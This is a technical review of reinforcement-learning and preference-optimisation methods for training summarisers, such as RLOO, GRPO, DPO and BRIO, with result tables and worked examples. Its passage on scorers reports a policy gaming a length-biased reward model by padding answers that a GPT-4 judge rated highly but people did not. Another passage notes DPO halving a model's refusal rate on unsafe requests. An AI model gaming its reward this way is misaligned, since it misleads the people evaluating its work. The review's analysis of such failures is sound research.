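Ahmadian and colleagues trained the open model Pythia-6.9B on the TL;DR data. Every method except DPO optimised scores from the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with the reference summaries on 1,000 test samples. The researchers also used the methods to train Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where GPT-4 compared the models' replies with the ones people had preferred.

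The table gives win rates in percent. RAFT samples k outputs and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ set to 1 and no clipping or probability ratio, but it still has a value network.

| Method | TL;DR | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
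| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the gap between two win rates near 70% has a standard error of about two points. REINFORCE's lead of 3.1 points over PPO on TL;DR could therefore be chance, but RLOO's lead of 10.3 points almost certainly isn't. Some of RLOO's lead probably comes from sampling several summaries of each post, since RAFT does the same without a policy gradient and also beats PPO.

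RLOO makes better use of those samples than RAFT, which discards all but the highest-scoring one. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's at the two higher noise levels (standard deviations of 3 and 5). Noise can easily give a worse candidate the highest score, and RAFT then trains on it. Any method that trains only on the highest-scoring candidate probably has the same weakness.

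Ahmadian and colleagues tested variance more directly in two further experiments. Using Llama and the dialogue data, they ran PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose with each increase in λ, so the best result came at λ = 1, the setting with the most variance and least bias. They also found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that turning it off did no harm and may have helped slightly.

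Clipping might matter more when the trainer reuses each batch more heavily. These runs took two gradient steps per batch, whereas OpenAI trained its summariser with four passes over each batch.

### Does a strong starting model solve the problem?

Ahmadian and colleagues explain these results by the quality of the starting model. A trained language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its large vocabulary adds less noise than its size suggests. In a Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning, they found that the most likely token received about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens together received more than 90%.

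In the example with "approved" and "passed", if the model already gives "approved" a probability of 0.99, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate (with a baseline) falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. A single unlucky batch is then less likely to damage the model. However, the true gradient falls even more, from 0.05 to 0.002, so the noise is about 50 times the signal instead of 10, and the model can still be slow to learn which word is better.

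Older evidence points the other way. Ahmadian and colleagues cite seven studies from 2016 to 2022 as evidence that REINFORCE has high variance and fails when there are many possible actions, as in language. They attribute this to those models starting from random or weak weights. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by running the same algorithm from both a weak start and a strong one. The recurrent summariser that Paulus and colleagues trained in 2017 fits neither view well. It was tiny by today's standards, yet its policy gradient raised ROUGE without much trouble. Its summaries became unreadable because of what the training rewarded, which lower variance would not have fixed.

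The comparison may also be a little unfair to PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵. Huang and colleagues used a rate between those two, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for all their PPO runs on TL;DR, including those with a Pythia model of the same size. On the dialogue data, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, so very short replies would naturally do badly. The PPO result looks more like a failed run than a measure of what PPO can do. Still, a method that fails this easily is hard to tune, which is one of the complaints against PPO.

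### What the study is cited for

Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on controlling summaries cites *Back to Basics* and two other papers to support its complaints about the variance, instability and computational demands of PPO and DPO. *Back to Basics* supports part of this, listing PPO's memory use and sensitivity to tuning as known problems. But its main finding on variance is that PPO's techniques for reducing it aren't worth the bias they introduce, and that simpler methods with noisier estimates do better. It also reports that DPO came last on TL;DR, but this doesn't show that DPO is noisy.

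The complaint about PPO's demands on memory and time has good support elsewhere. According to *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), by the open-source AI company Hugging Face, RLOO uses about 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO and runs twice as fast with models of 1 billion parameters and up to three times as fast with models of 6.9 billion. Hugging Face describes RLOO's win rate as competitive with PPO's, which is a weaker result than a ten-point lead. The company still supports RLOO in its training library, according to its *RLOO Trainer* documentation.

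*Back to Basics* leaves open some questions that matter for summarisation. It used GPT-4 as the only judge of quality and didn't check GPT-4's choices against people's. It also didn't test ROUGE or similar metrics as rewards, or study over-optimisation. RLOO raised the reward model's score more effectively than PPO did, so it might also start to over-optimise sooner.

### GRPO, and what happens when candidates tie

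Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for training summarisers, became popular through its success in mathematics. Like RLOO, it compares the outputs for one prompt with each other, but it also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

GRPO gives every token in a summary the same advantage. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that this is the only difference from PPO. GRPO keeps the clipped objective and a KL penalty against the reference model.

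Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 would give almost the same advantages. GRPO's advantages therefore don't reflect whether the rewards for a post's candidates differ a lot or only slightly.

When all the candidates score the same, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The small constant ε keeps the formula from dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is zero. The group then affects the gradient only through the KL penalty, so generating and scoring its summaries used compute without providing any training signal about quality.

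Ties are likely when a language model gives whole-number ratings. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for example, the standard GRPO runs sample four outputs per prompt, and a Qwen3-14B judge rates each from 1 to 10. *SAW* (2026) uses a Gemini model to rate TL;DR summaries, with a prompt that describes quality in two-point bands. The 7–8 band is for summaries that are accurate but miss one secondary detail, which would include many decent summaries of a post.

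Near-ties cause a different problem. If three summaries get 8 and the fourth gets 9, the advantages are −0.58 for each 8 and 1.73 for the 9. They are the same if the three lower scores are 2 instead of 8. A one-point difference that the judge might reverse on a second reading therefore counts as much as a seven-point difference. RLOO would give the second group seven times as much weight as the first.

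### Using only the order

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further and discard the sizes of the gaps altogether. They argue that a reward model, which learns from choices between pairs, should be better at telling which of two summaries is better than by how much. GOPO ranks the G candidates for each prompt and spaces their advantages evenly between 2 and −2:

Aᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) · 4 / (G − 1)

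The experiments used eight candidates, so the best gets 2, the next 1.43, and so on down to −2 for the worst. The formula does not handle ties, so it suits a reward model with finely graded scores better than a judge that gives whole numbers.

Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on TL;DR with GOPO and with GRPO, using the same reward model for both. GPT-5 compared the summaries on five criteria, and the majority decided the winner. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons at every checkpoint and sampling temperature. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO led early on, but its win rate over the last five of ten checkpoints averaged only 51%.

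In one example, a poster who gets headaches on a diet rules out caffeine withdrawal because they still drink coffee. Late in training, the GRPO summary still said that the poster avoids caffeine, while the GOPO summary correctly said that they had ruled it out as a cause. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

GOPO's gradients are noisier than GRPO's. Under some simplifying assumptions, Choi and colleagues prove that the variance is larger by a factor of 4(G + 1) / [3(G − 1)], where G is the number of candidates. For eight candidates, the factor is 1.71. This is another case of higher variance accompanying better results, but here the variance is higher because GOPO's advantages are larger on average, which increases both the signal and the noise. The effect may be partly like that of a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty, and GOPO did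 move away from the reference model faster. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain comes from using ranks.

### Instability from reused samples

In *GVPO++*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) think that GRPO is unstable because it reuses old samples. Like PPO, GRPO multiplies each advantage by the probability ratio ρ, which can become huge if the policy has drifted far from the version that generated the samples. Clipping the ratio prevents this but introduces bias.

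Their method, GVPO, avoids the ratio by giving the policy a target. For each of k summaries, it takes β · log(p(Yᵢ) / q(Yᵢ)), where p is the policy and q an earlier or reference model. Zhang and colleagues call this the implicit reward. The loss is

½ · Σᵢ [ (implicit rewardᵢ − mean implicit reward) − (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ]²

Suppose two summaries have rewards of 3 and 1, and β is 1. The loss is zero when the policy has multiplied the odds of the better summary against the worse by e², or about 7.4. If the policy goes further, the loss pushes it back. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss also best balances reward against KL divergence. The samples can come from any model that could have written everything q could.

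GVPO was tested on TL;DR with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Three crowd workers compared 100 samples and preferred GVPO's summaries to DPO's by 66% to 34%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 chose GVPO's summaries between 60% and 75% of the time. The human ratings make this better evidence than GPT-4's verdicts alone, but the test didn't include GRPO, so it can't show whether GRPO is unstable on summaries.

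The comparison with GRPO was on mathematics. GVPO scored higher, but its results did not vary consistently less across ten random seeds. The standard deviation on MATH500 was 1.35 points for GRPO and 0.98 for GVPO, while on OlympiadBench it was 0.74 for GRPO and 1.08 for GVPO.

Training did become unstable in a further experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of the GVPO loss that restrain the policy and kept only the reward minus the group mean. Training went well at first, then diverged after about a tenth of the run. The model was already good at mathematics, so starting from a strong model doesn't make every simple policy gradient stable. This doesn't contradict Ahmadian and colleagues, because their REINFORCE and RLOO runs kept a KL penalty in the reward and used a learning rate five times lower.

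### The same algorithm with different scorers

If variance were the main problem, changing the algorithm should matter more than changing the scorer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) kept the algorithm fixed and changed the scorer. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to write long answers to questions and instructions. These answers are not summaries, but two of the four scorers, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, are also used to evaluate summaries. The other two were a general reward model with 3 billion parameters and PrefBERT, the paper's own model with 150 million parameters, which compares an answer with a reference and predicts a human rating from 1 to 5.

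GPT-4 rated the answers out of 5, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter policies:

| Reward in training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
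| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

The small differences in the human column are not reliable. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets the overall figure covers, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. But the general reward model's rating is much too far below the others to dismiss for this reason.

That reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, and by step 60 the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated this run's answers highest of all, but the human raters found them bloated and rated them well below the starting model's. The win rates in *Back to Basics* and *GOPO* also come from language-model judges, so they could hide the same kind of problem.

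Training on ROUGE-L failed less obviously. GPT-4 rated the 3-billion-parameter model slightly lower after training and the 1.5-billion-parameter model much lower, with the smaller model falling from 3.21 to 2.62. The larger model's ROUGE-L score rose by only 0.05 during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the scores varied too little to give a useful signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a narrow range of scores doesn't by itself make the updates weaker. A more likely explanation is that the order of the scores is a poor guide to which long answer is better.

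Some newer work includes a length penalty in the reward. *SUMONE* trains a summariser to condense an AI agent's history. A frozen model uses the summary to reconstruct hidden parts of the history, and a judge scores the reconstruction for precision and recall. A longer summary makes reconstruction easier, so the reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the summary's length. If the penalty's weight were 0.5, using another tenth of the maximum length would lower the reward by 0.05 unless the extra text also raised precision or recall. To increase the reward, it would have to raise them by more than 0.05 in total. This removes the incentive to pad, but someone has to choose the weight, and the right value depends on how much detail readers want.

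## DPO on evaluator scores: FeedSum and SummLlama3

DPO aims at the same objective as PPO but generates no summaries during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the objective OpenAI had used for its Reddit summariser and worked out the form of the optimal policy. They found that a simple classification loss on pairs of outputs could train a model towards that policy.

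### From the PPO objective to a loss on pairs

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model q:

J = Σ p(Y | X) · r(X, Y) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

If p could be any probability distribution over summaries, the one with the highest J would be

p*(Y | X) = q(Y | X) · exp( r(X, Y) / β ) / Z(X)

where Z(X) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives J = β · log Z(X) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). Only the last term depends on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when p equals p*.

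Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(X) is a sum over every possible summary. But it can be solved for the reward:

r(X, Y) = β · log( p*(Y | X) / q(Y | X) ) + β · log Z(X)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two summaries. Z(X) is the same for both summaries of a document, so it cancels. What remains expresses people's preferences in terms of the policy alone. The DPO loss is minus the log of the probability that this formula gives to the preferred summary Y₊ over the rejected one Y₋, with the model in training in place of p*:

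L = −log σ( β · [ log( p(Y₊ | X) / q(Y₊ | X) ) − log( p(Y₋ | X) / q(Y₋ | X) ) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the loss for training a reward model, except that β · log(p/q), the implicit reward that GVPO also uses, replaces the reward model's score. Its gradient is

∇L = −β · w · [ ∇log p(Y₊ | X) − ∇log p(Y₋ | X) ]

where w is σ of the rejected summary's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and w is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1. Once training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 20, w falls to 0.12, and at 50 it is 0.007. If the gap has moved by 20 in the wrong direction, w is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate. Since w never quite reaches zero, DPO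 is in effect a soft ranking loss, in which a wider gap always helps a little.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on TL;DR, using GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OpenAI's human comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because when Ahmadian and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia a year later, PPO's win rate was one point higher, a difference well within the noise.

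The reduction in computation from using DPO instead of PPO is clearer than the difference in quality. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that DPO doesn't require training a reward model or a value network, or generating text from the policy during training.

### Turning scores into pairs

Rafailov and colleagues trained their summariser on human choices between summaries. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) used a language model's scores instead. An earlier project had spent more than $30,000 on human ratings of 2,025 summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, or about $15 per summary. At that price, rating the 125,000 summaries in their dataset, FeedSum, would have cost nearly $2 million.

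The researchers took 2,000 documents from each of seven domains: news, how-to articles, government reports, medical papers, everyday conversations, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised each document: three older summarisers such as BART, seven open language models, and three commercial models, including GPT-4 Turbo. This produced 182,000 summaries, of which 125,000 remained after the researchers removed documents that were too long and cases where the scoring had failed.

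A summary can be the preferred one in a pair, usually called the chosen summary, if it averages at least 80% across the three criteria. Another summary of the same document can be the rejected one if it scores at least 20 percentage points lower. For ratings from 1 to 5, the thresholds are a score of 4 and a gap of one point.

In one pair, the chosen summary, by GPT-4 Turbo, scored 100% for faithfulness, 60% for completeness and 100% for conciseness, an average of 87%. The rejected summary, by Mistral-7B, scored 25%, 60% and 50%, an average of 45%. Both contained the same share of the key facts, so this pair provides little information about completeness.

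### Four kinds of feedback

Song and colleagues scored the summaries in four ways, made 92,000 pairs from each set of scores, and trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set of pairs. The fourth scoring method used FineSurE, an earlier project with the same lead author.

The table shows how well each kind of feedback correlated with human scores. It also gives the trained model's average score over the three criteria, first from FineSurE and then from human annotators.

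| Feedback | Correlation with people | FineSurE average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (Llama3-8B) | – | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| C1: one 1–5 rating from Llama3-8B | 0.358 | 0.628 | 0.787 |
| C2: one 1–5 rating from Llama3-70B | 0.470 | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| C3: three 1–5 ratings from Llama3-70B | 0.589 | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| C4: three FineSurE percentages from Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.735 | 0.879 |
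| No DPO (Llama3-70B) | – | 0.671 | 0.801 |

C3's ratings matched human scores better than C2's, but the summariser trained on them was no better. Song and colleagues attribute this to which summaries were in the pairs. In C2 and C3, the three older models wrote 74% and 81% of the rejected summaries but only about 5–6% of the chosen ones, so a model could satisfy most of these pairs by not writing like BART. In C4, the older models wrote 31% of the rejected summaries and 19% of the chosen ones, much closer to their share of the thirteen models, so the pairs depended more on the content of each summary.

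FineSurE with Llama3-70B both made the C4 pairs and produced the automatic results, so C4 had an advantage in that column. The human column is better evidence, though it covers only 70 documents per system. The annotators also applied FineSurE's three definitions. They confirmed that the model had improved on what it was trained for, but were not asked which summary they preferred.

The C4 model, released as SummLlama3-8B, beat the untrained Llama3-70B-Instruct on all three criteria in the human evaluation: faithfulness (0.980 to 0.953), completeness (0.697 to 0.659) and conciseness (0.959 to 0.792). About 70% of its lead in the average score comes from conciseness, and some of that may reflect SummLlama3's bias towards short summaries. The same DPO training on the C4 pairs raised the 70B model's FineSurE average from 0.671 to 0.779, above the 8B model's 0.735.

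### DPO, imitation and PPO on the same data

Song and colleagues also trained the 8B model to imitate the best of the thirteen summaries of each document, by C4 score. This raised its FineSurE average from 0.632 to 0.672, less than half of DPO's gain. It also made the model copy more from the source document. The share of word sequences not found in the source fell from 0.696 to 0.588, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 0.691.

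The main DPO run had twice as many training steps as the imitation run and more summaries to learn from. But a smaller DPO run, with 13,000 pairs and the same number of steps as the imitation run, still reached 0.707. This suggests that the rejected summaries help, and that most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand pairs.

PPO averaged 0.619, slightly below the untrained model. This poor result was due more to the scorer than to PPO. Song and colleagues trained an 8B reward model on the C4 pairs, and its scores correlated at only 0.781 with those of the 70B judge. PPO optimised the 8B model's scores, while DPO used pairs that came directly from the judge. Song and colleagues focused on DPO partly because PPO has to generate new summaries throughout training, which is slow with long documents.

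### Training on one criterion at a time

In another experiment, Song and colleagues made the pairs from one criterion at a time. FineSurE gave these scores:

| Pairs based on | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
| Average of all three (C4) | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

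Each model did best on the criterion it was trained for. Training on conciseness almost doubled that score but lowered completeness by 9 points. The definition of conciseness explains this, since a model can raise its score by leaving out any sentence that might not match a key fact. Training on completeness slightly lowered the other two scores.

Training on pairs based on the average score improved all three scores. It also worked better than training three separate models and averaging their weights, which gave 0.902, 0.608 and 0.591. However, a summary chosen for its higher average may be less complete than the rejected one if it is much more concise, and DPO then trains the model towards the less complete summary.

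### Pairs without human labels or scores

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) used no scorer in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. In their method, MPO, one model writes two summaries of each document. The model writes the chosen summary by beam search, which keeps track of several likely partial summaries and returns the most probable complete one it finds. It writes the rejected summary by random sampling, often at a temperature so high that the text is mostly irrelevant. The assumption is that beam search stays closer to the source.

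On TL;DR with GPT-J, MPO raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports the summary, from 89.2 to 91.6. DPO trained on OpenAI's human comparisons scored 88.1. Choi and colleagues also report that people preferred MPO's summaries to DPO's 51% of the time, but this figure means little because they chose 50 posts on which MPO's summary had the higher AlignScore and 50 on which DPO's did. Raters who always preferred the higher-scoring summary would have produced a tie. More usefully, people preferred the higher-scoring summary on 69 of the 100 posts. GPT-3.5 compared the two methods on more than 5,000 posts and chose MPO's summary 50.3% of the time with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 47.3% with beam search.

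After repeated rounds of MPO, the summaries copied more and more from the posts. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, and beam search already favoured copying.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) again used scorers to select preference pairs. They chose two factuality metrics that take little compute and kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both. On short news summaries, training on these pairs raised BART's AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6, while MPO reached 62.0. But the imitation-trained model's summaries won seven of eight comparisons of overall quality judged by GPT-4o mini.

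Ye and colleagues first tried using metric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. They report that the models often forgot what they had learned before, unless both the summariser and the metric were large. They give no figures, but this somewhat supports the complaint that reinforcement learning is unstable. They never saw such forgetting with DPO.

### Variance and cost

DPO avoids the sampling noise of policy gradients, but its gradient still depends on which pairs are in a batch, as in imitation training. Wrong labels add more noise.

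DPO can still be unstable from run to run in some settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice with DPO on maths problems, changing only the random seed, and got 16.5% and 12.4% of the answers right. Three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reference model adds a forward pass for each summary but no gradient computation. The pairs and the reference model stay fixed during training, so a trainer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities beforehand, store two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory. Training on a pair then takes roughly twice as much compute as imitation training on one summary. A dataset like FeedSum also requires generating and scoring the candidates, but a ranking loss on the same candidates would require that too.

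### Putting the size of the gap back

DPO's pairs, like any ranking, don't record how far apart the scores are. *TrueBrief* (2026), which uses DPO to make small summarisers more faithful, matches one chosen summary with several rejected ones and treats the rejected ones as equally bad, so it also discards their order.

Margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO) restores the size of the gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace DPO's target probability of 1 with

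t = σ(γ · m)

where m is the difference between the two scores and γ sets how strongly it counts. If d is the difference between the implicit rewards, the loss is

L = −t · log σ(d) − (1 − t) · log σ(−d)

With γ = 0.5, a one-point gap gives a target of 0.62 and a six-point gap gives 0.95. The loss is lowest when d equals γ · m. Increasing d beyond that point raises the loss, whereas in DPO it always lowers the loss slightly.

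Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on chat, where GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10. Trained on response pairs scored by GPT-4, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 with MMPO and 7.40 with DPO. With noisier training scores based on Reddit votes, the model scored 7.23 with MMPO, while DPO lowered its score from 6.84 to 6.49. In a third pass over the GPT-4 data, the gap between implicit rewards widened sharply with DPO and the chat score dropped, but the score with MMPO kept improving.

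Kim and colleagues did not train any summarisers, so it isn't clear how much MMPO would help with FeedSum. FeedSum's 20-point threshold already removes the closest pairs, whose order is most likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that removing close pairs could help with the noisy vote data but made results worse with GPT-4's scores.

### Pairs that other models wrote

Llama3-8B was not one of FeedSum's thirteen summarisers, so all the training pairs were off-policy. Much of the DPO training might go towards avoiding mistakes that Llama3-8B would never make, and the pairs might not cover some that it often makes.

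*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) used TL;DR to test the effect of fresher pairs. In each round, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two new summaries of every post, and a larger reward model chose the better one. The comparison run reused the first round's pairs for five passes. Its results levelled off early and got worse after the first pass, while the run with new pairs did much better on both win rate and reward. The model had written the first round's summaries itself, so even a model's own samples go out of date. However, the run with new pairs also used a larger number of distinct summaries, which may account for some of its advantage.

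Generating new pairs in every round requires sampling and scoring during training, which DPO was meant to avoid. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise in which the current model generates one batch of pairs before training starts, and the trainer mixes them with existing pairs.

### When the preferred summary becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries, so it can fall while both summaries become less probable. If the log-probabilities start at −30 and −32 and end at −33 and −58, the gap widens by 23. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the chosen summary has become 20 times less probable.

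Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It does no harm if the lost probability goes to equally good outputs, but sometimes it goes to much worse ones. When they trained a small model to answer "No" rather than "Never", the probability of "No" fell in the worst case from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In a larger test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

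They show mathematically that the effect is stronger when the model represents the two outputs similarly, because lowering the probability of one then also lowers the probability of the other. This is a concern for summarisation, since two summaries of one document often have a lot in common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

In an extreme example from MPO, Choi and colleagues used greedy decoding instead of random sampling for the rejected summaries, which made the pairs very similar. AlignScore fell to 52.0, and ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 0.9, so the output shared almost no words with the references. But similarity can't be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues trained BART on pairs made the same way and got an AlignScore of 36.3 when they always preferred the beam-search summary, but 86.1 when their two metrics chose the winner. Similar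 pairs seem to do much more harm when many of the labels are wrong.

DPO may do less harm to summaries than to some other kinds of output. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. A document has many acceptable summaries, so the probability that training examples lose can move to more good alternatives. SummLlama3's human ratings also show that DPO can improve a summariser whatever happens to the probabilities of the training examples.

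A common remedy is to add an imitation loss on the chosen summaries. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used this remedy and found little decline in the chosen outputs' probability, but did not test the same set-up without the added loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing the most similar pairs worked better than adding an imitation loss.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO's loss to address these problems. Li compared the original with 19 of them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each version was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with five seeds. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than the original, which averaged 49.8%. One, SimPO, was significantly worse at 38.2%, but in a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 85.8%, compared with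 83.9% for DPO.

Li concludes that changing the loss hardly matters, but the experiment is too small to show that. The two best versions, ORPO and DPOP, scored about 4 points higher than DPO, but the differences were not significant in the corrected test. Both help keep the preferred answer's probability up, which might well matter on maths problems. A software bug also made 12 of the 20 versions finish with identical losses on every seed, so the five runs were not fully independent.

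Li tested a few of the methods on harder maths problems and on general reasoning and common-sense questions, where they differed by about half a point. Li did not test them on summarisation. The most relevant GSM8K result for ranking losses comes from the hinge version of DPO, which replaces the logistic curve with a loss that is zero once the gap is wide enough. It scored 49.9%, almost exactly the same as DPO.

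## BRIO: ranking candidates by ROUGE

BART gave the better of two summaries the higher probability only 54.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues designed BRIO in 2022 to correct this, using a loss that compares candidate summaries with one another and needs no policy gradient. After this training, the model gave the better summary the higher probability 79.6% of the time.

The order in which a model's probabilities rank candidate summaries matters because most summarisers of that period generated text with beam search. If probability is a poor guide to quality, the search drops good partial summaries and keeps worse ones.

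### SimCLS, a separate ranker

*SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) had already used the same kind of loss, but to train a second model as the scorer for best-of-N selection. It left BART unchanged and used it to generate 16 candidate summaries per article. RoBERTa, a language model that encodes text but doesn't generate it, then turned the article and each candidate into vectors. The candidate whose vector was most similar to the article's became the final summary. During training, ROUGE scores determined the correct order of the candidates. ROUGE requires a reference summary, which a new article doesn't have, so RoBERTa had to predict which candidate would have the highest ROUGE score by comparing the candidates with the article alone.

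Selecting this way raised BART's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 44.39 to 46.67. Always picking the candidate with the best ROUGE score would have given 54.36, so the ranker achieved a little under a quarter of the possible gain. It also needed 16 candidates for every summary. BRIO trains the summariser itself to rank candidates, so it needs neither the extra candidates nor a separate ranker when generating summaries.

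### The margin ranking loss

Liu and colleagues also started with 16 candidates from the existing summariser for each training article, and sorted them by ROUGE so that Y₁ is the best. They gave each candidate a length-normalised log-probability

f(Y) = log p(Y | X) / |Y|^α

where |Y| is the number of tokens. The loss adds up a term for every pair in the list:

L_rank = Σ max(0, f(Yⱼ) − f(Yᵢ) + (j − i) · λ), for all i < j

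A pair of candidates adds nothing to the loss once the better candidate's model score exceeds the worse one's by the margin. The margin grows with the difference in rank, so the best candidate has to outscore the second by λ and the sixteenth by 15λ.

BRIO sets α to the value each model already used in beam search and tunes λ on validation data. On CNN/DailyMail, α was 2 and λ was 0.001. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, α was 0.6 and λ was 0.1. The two values of λ are not directly comparable, because the different powers of length put f on very different scales. For two 60-token summaries on CNN/DailyMail, a margin of 0.001 requires the better one to be about 37 times as probable as the next in rank. For two 25-token summaries on XSum, a margin of 0.1 requires it to be only about twice as probable.

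The full loss adds the ordinary imitation loss on the reference summary, also called cross-entropy:

L = L_SFT + γ · L_rank

### An example with four candidates

Suppose the summariser has written candidates A, B, C and D, and the margin is 0.1 per rank. In the table, "push" is how strongly one training step raises or lowers f for that candidate. The last column gives the advantages that RLOO would use.

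| Candidate | Score | f | Push from ranking loss | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.9 | +2 | +0.40 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.6 | −1 | +0.13 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.40 |

Two of the six pairs contribute to the loss. B scores 0.3 above A when it should score at least 0.1 below, which adds 0.4. C scores 0.1 above A when it should score at least 0.2 below, which adds 0.3. The other pairs are in the right order by a wide enough margin, so the total loss is 0.7. Each of the two pairs contributes a gradient of size 1 that pushes A's score up and the other candidate's score down. D's score has no gradient because it is already far enough below the others.

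RLOO makes B more likely because its score is above the average of the others, while the ranking loss makes B less likely because the model currently rates it above A, which is better. Each update suits a different way of generating summaries. If the summariser samples its output, making an above-average summary more likely raises the expected score. Beam search looks for the summary the model rates highest, so rating B above A can make it return the worse summary.

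If a trainer pairs A with D, the ranking loss is zero, because A already leads by 0.5 and needs only 0.3. DPO still raises A's probability and lowers D's at the start of training, because its loss depends only on how much the gap between them has changed from the reference model's gap.

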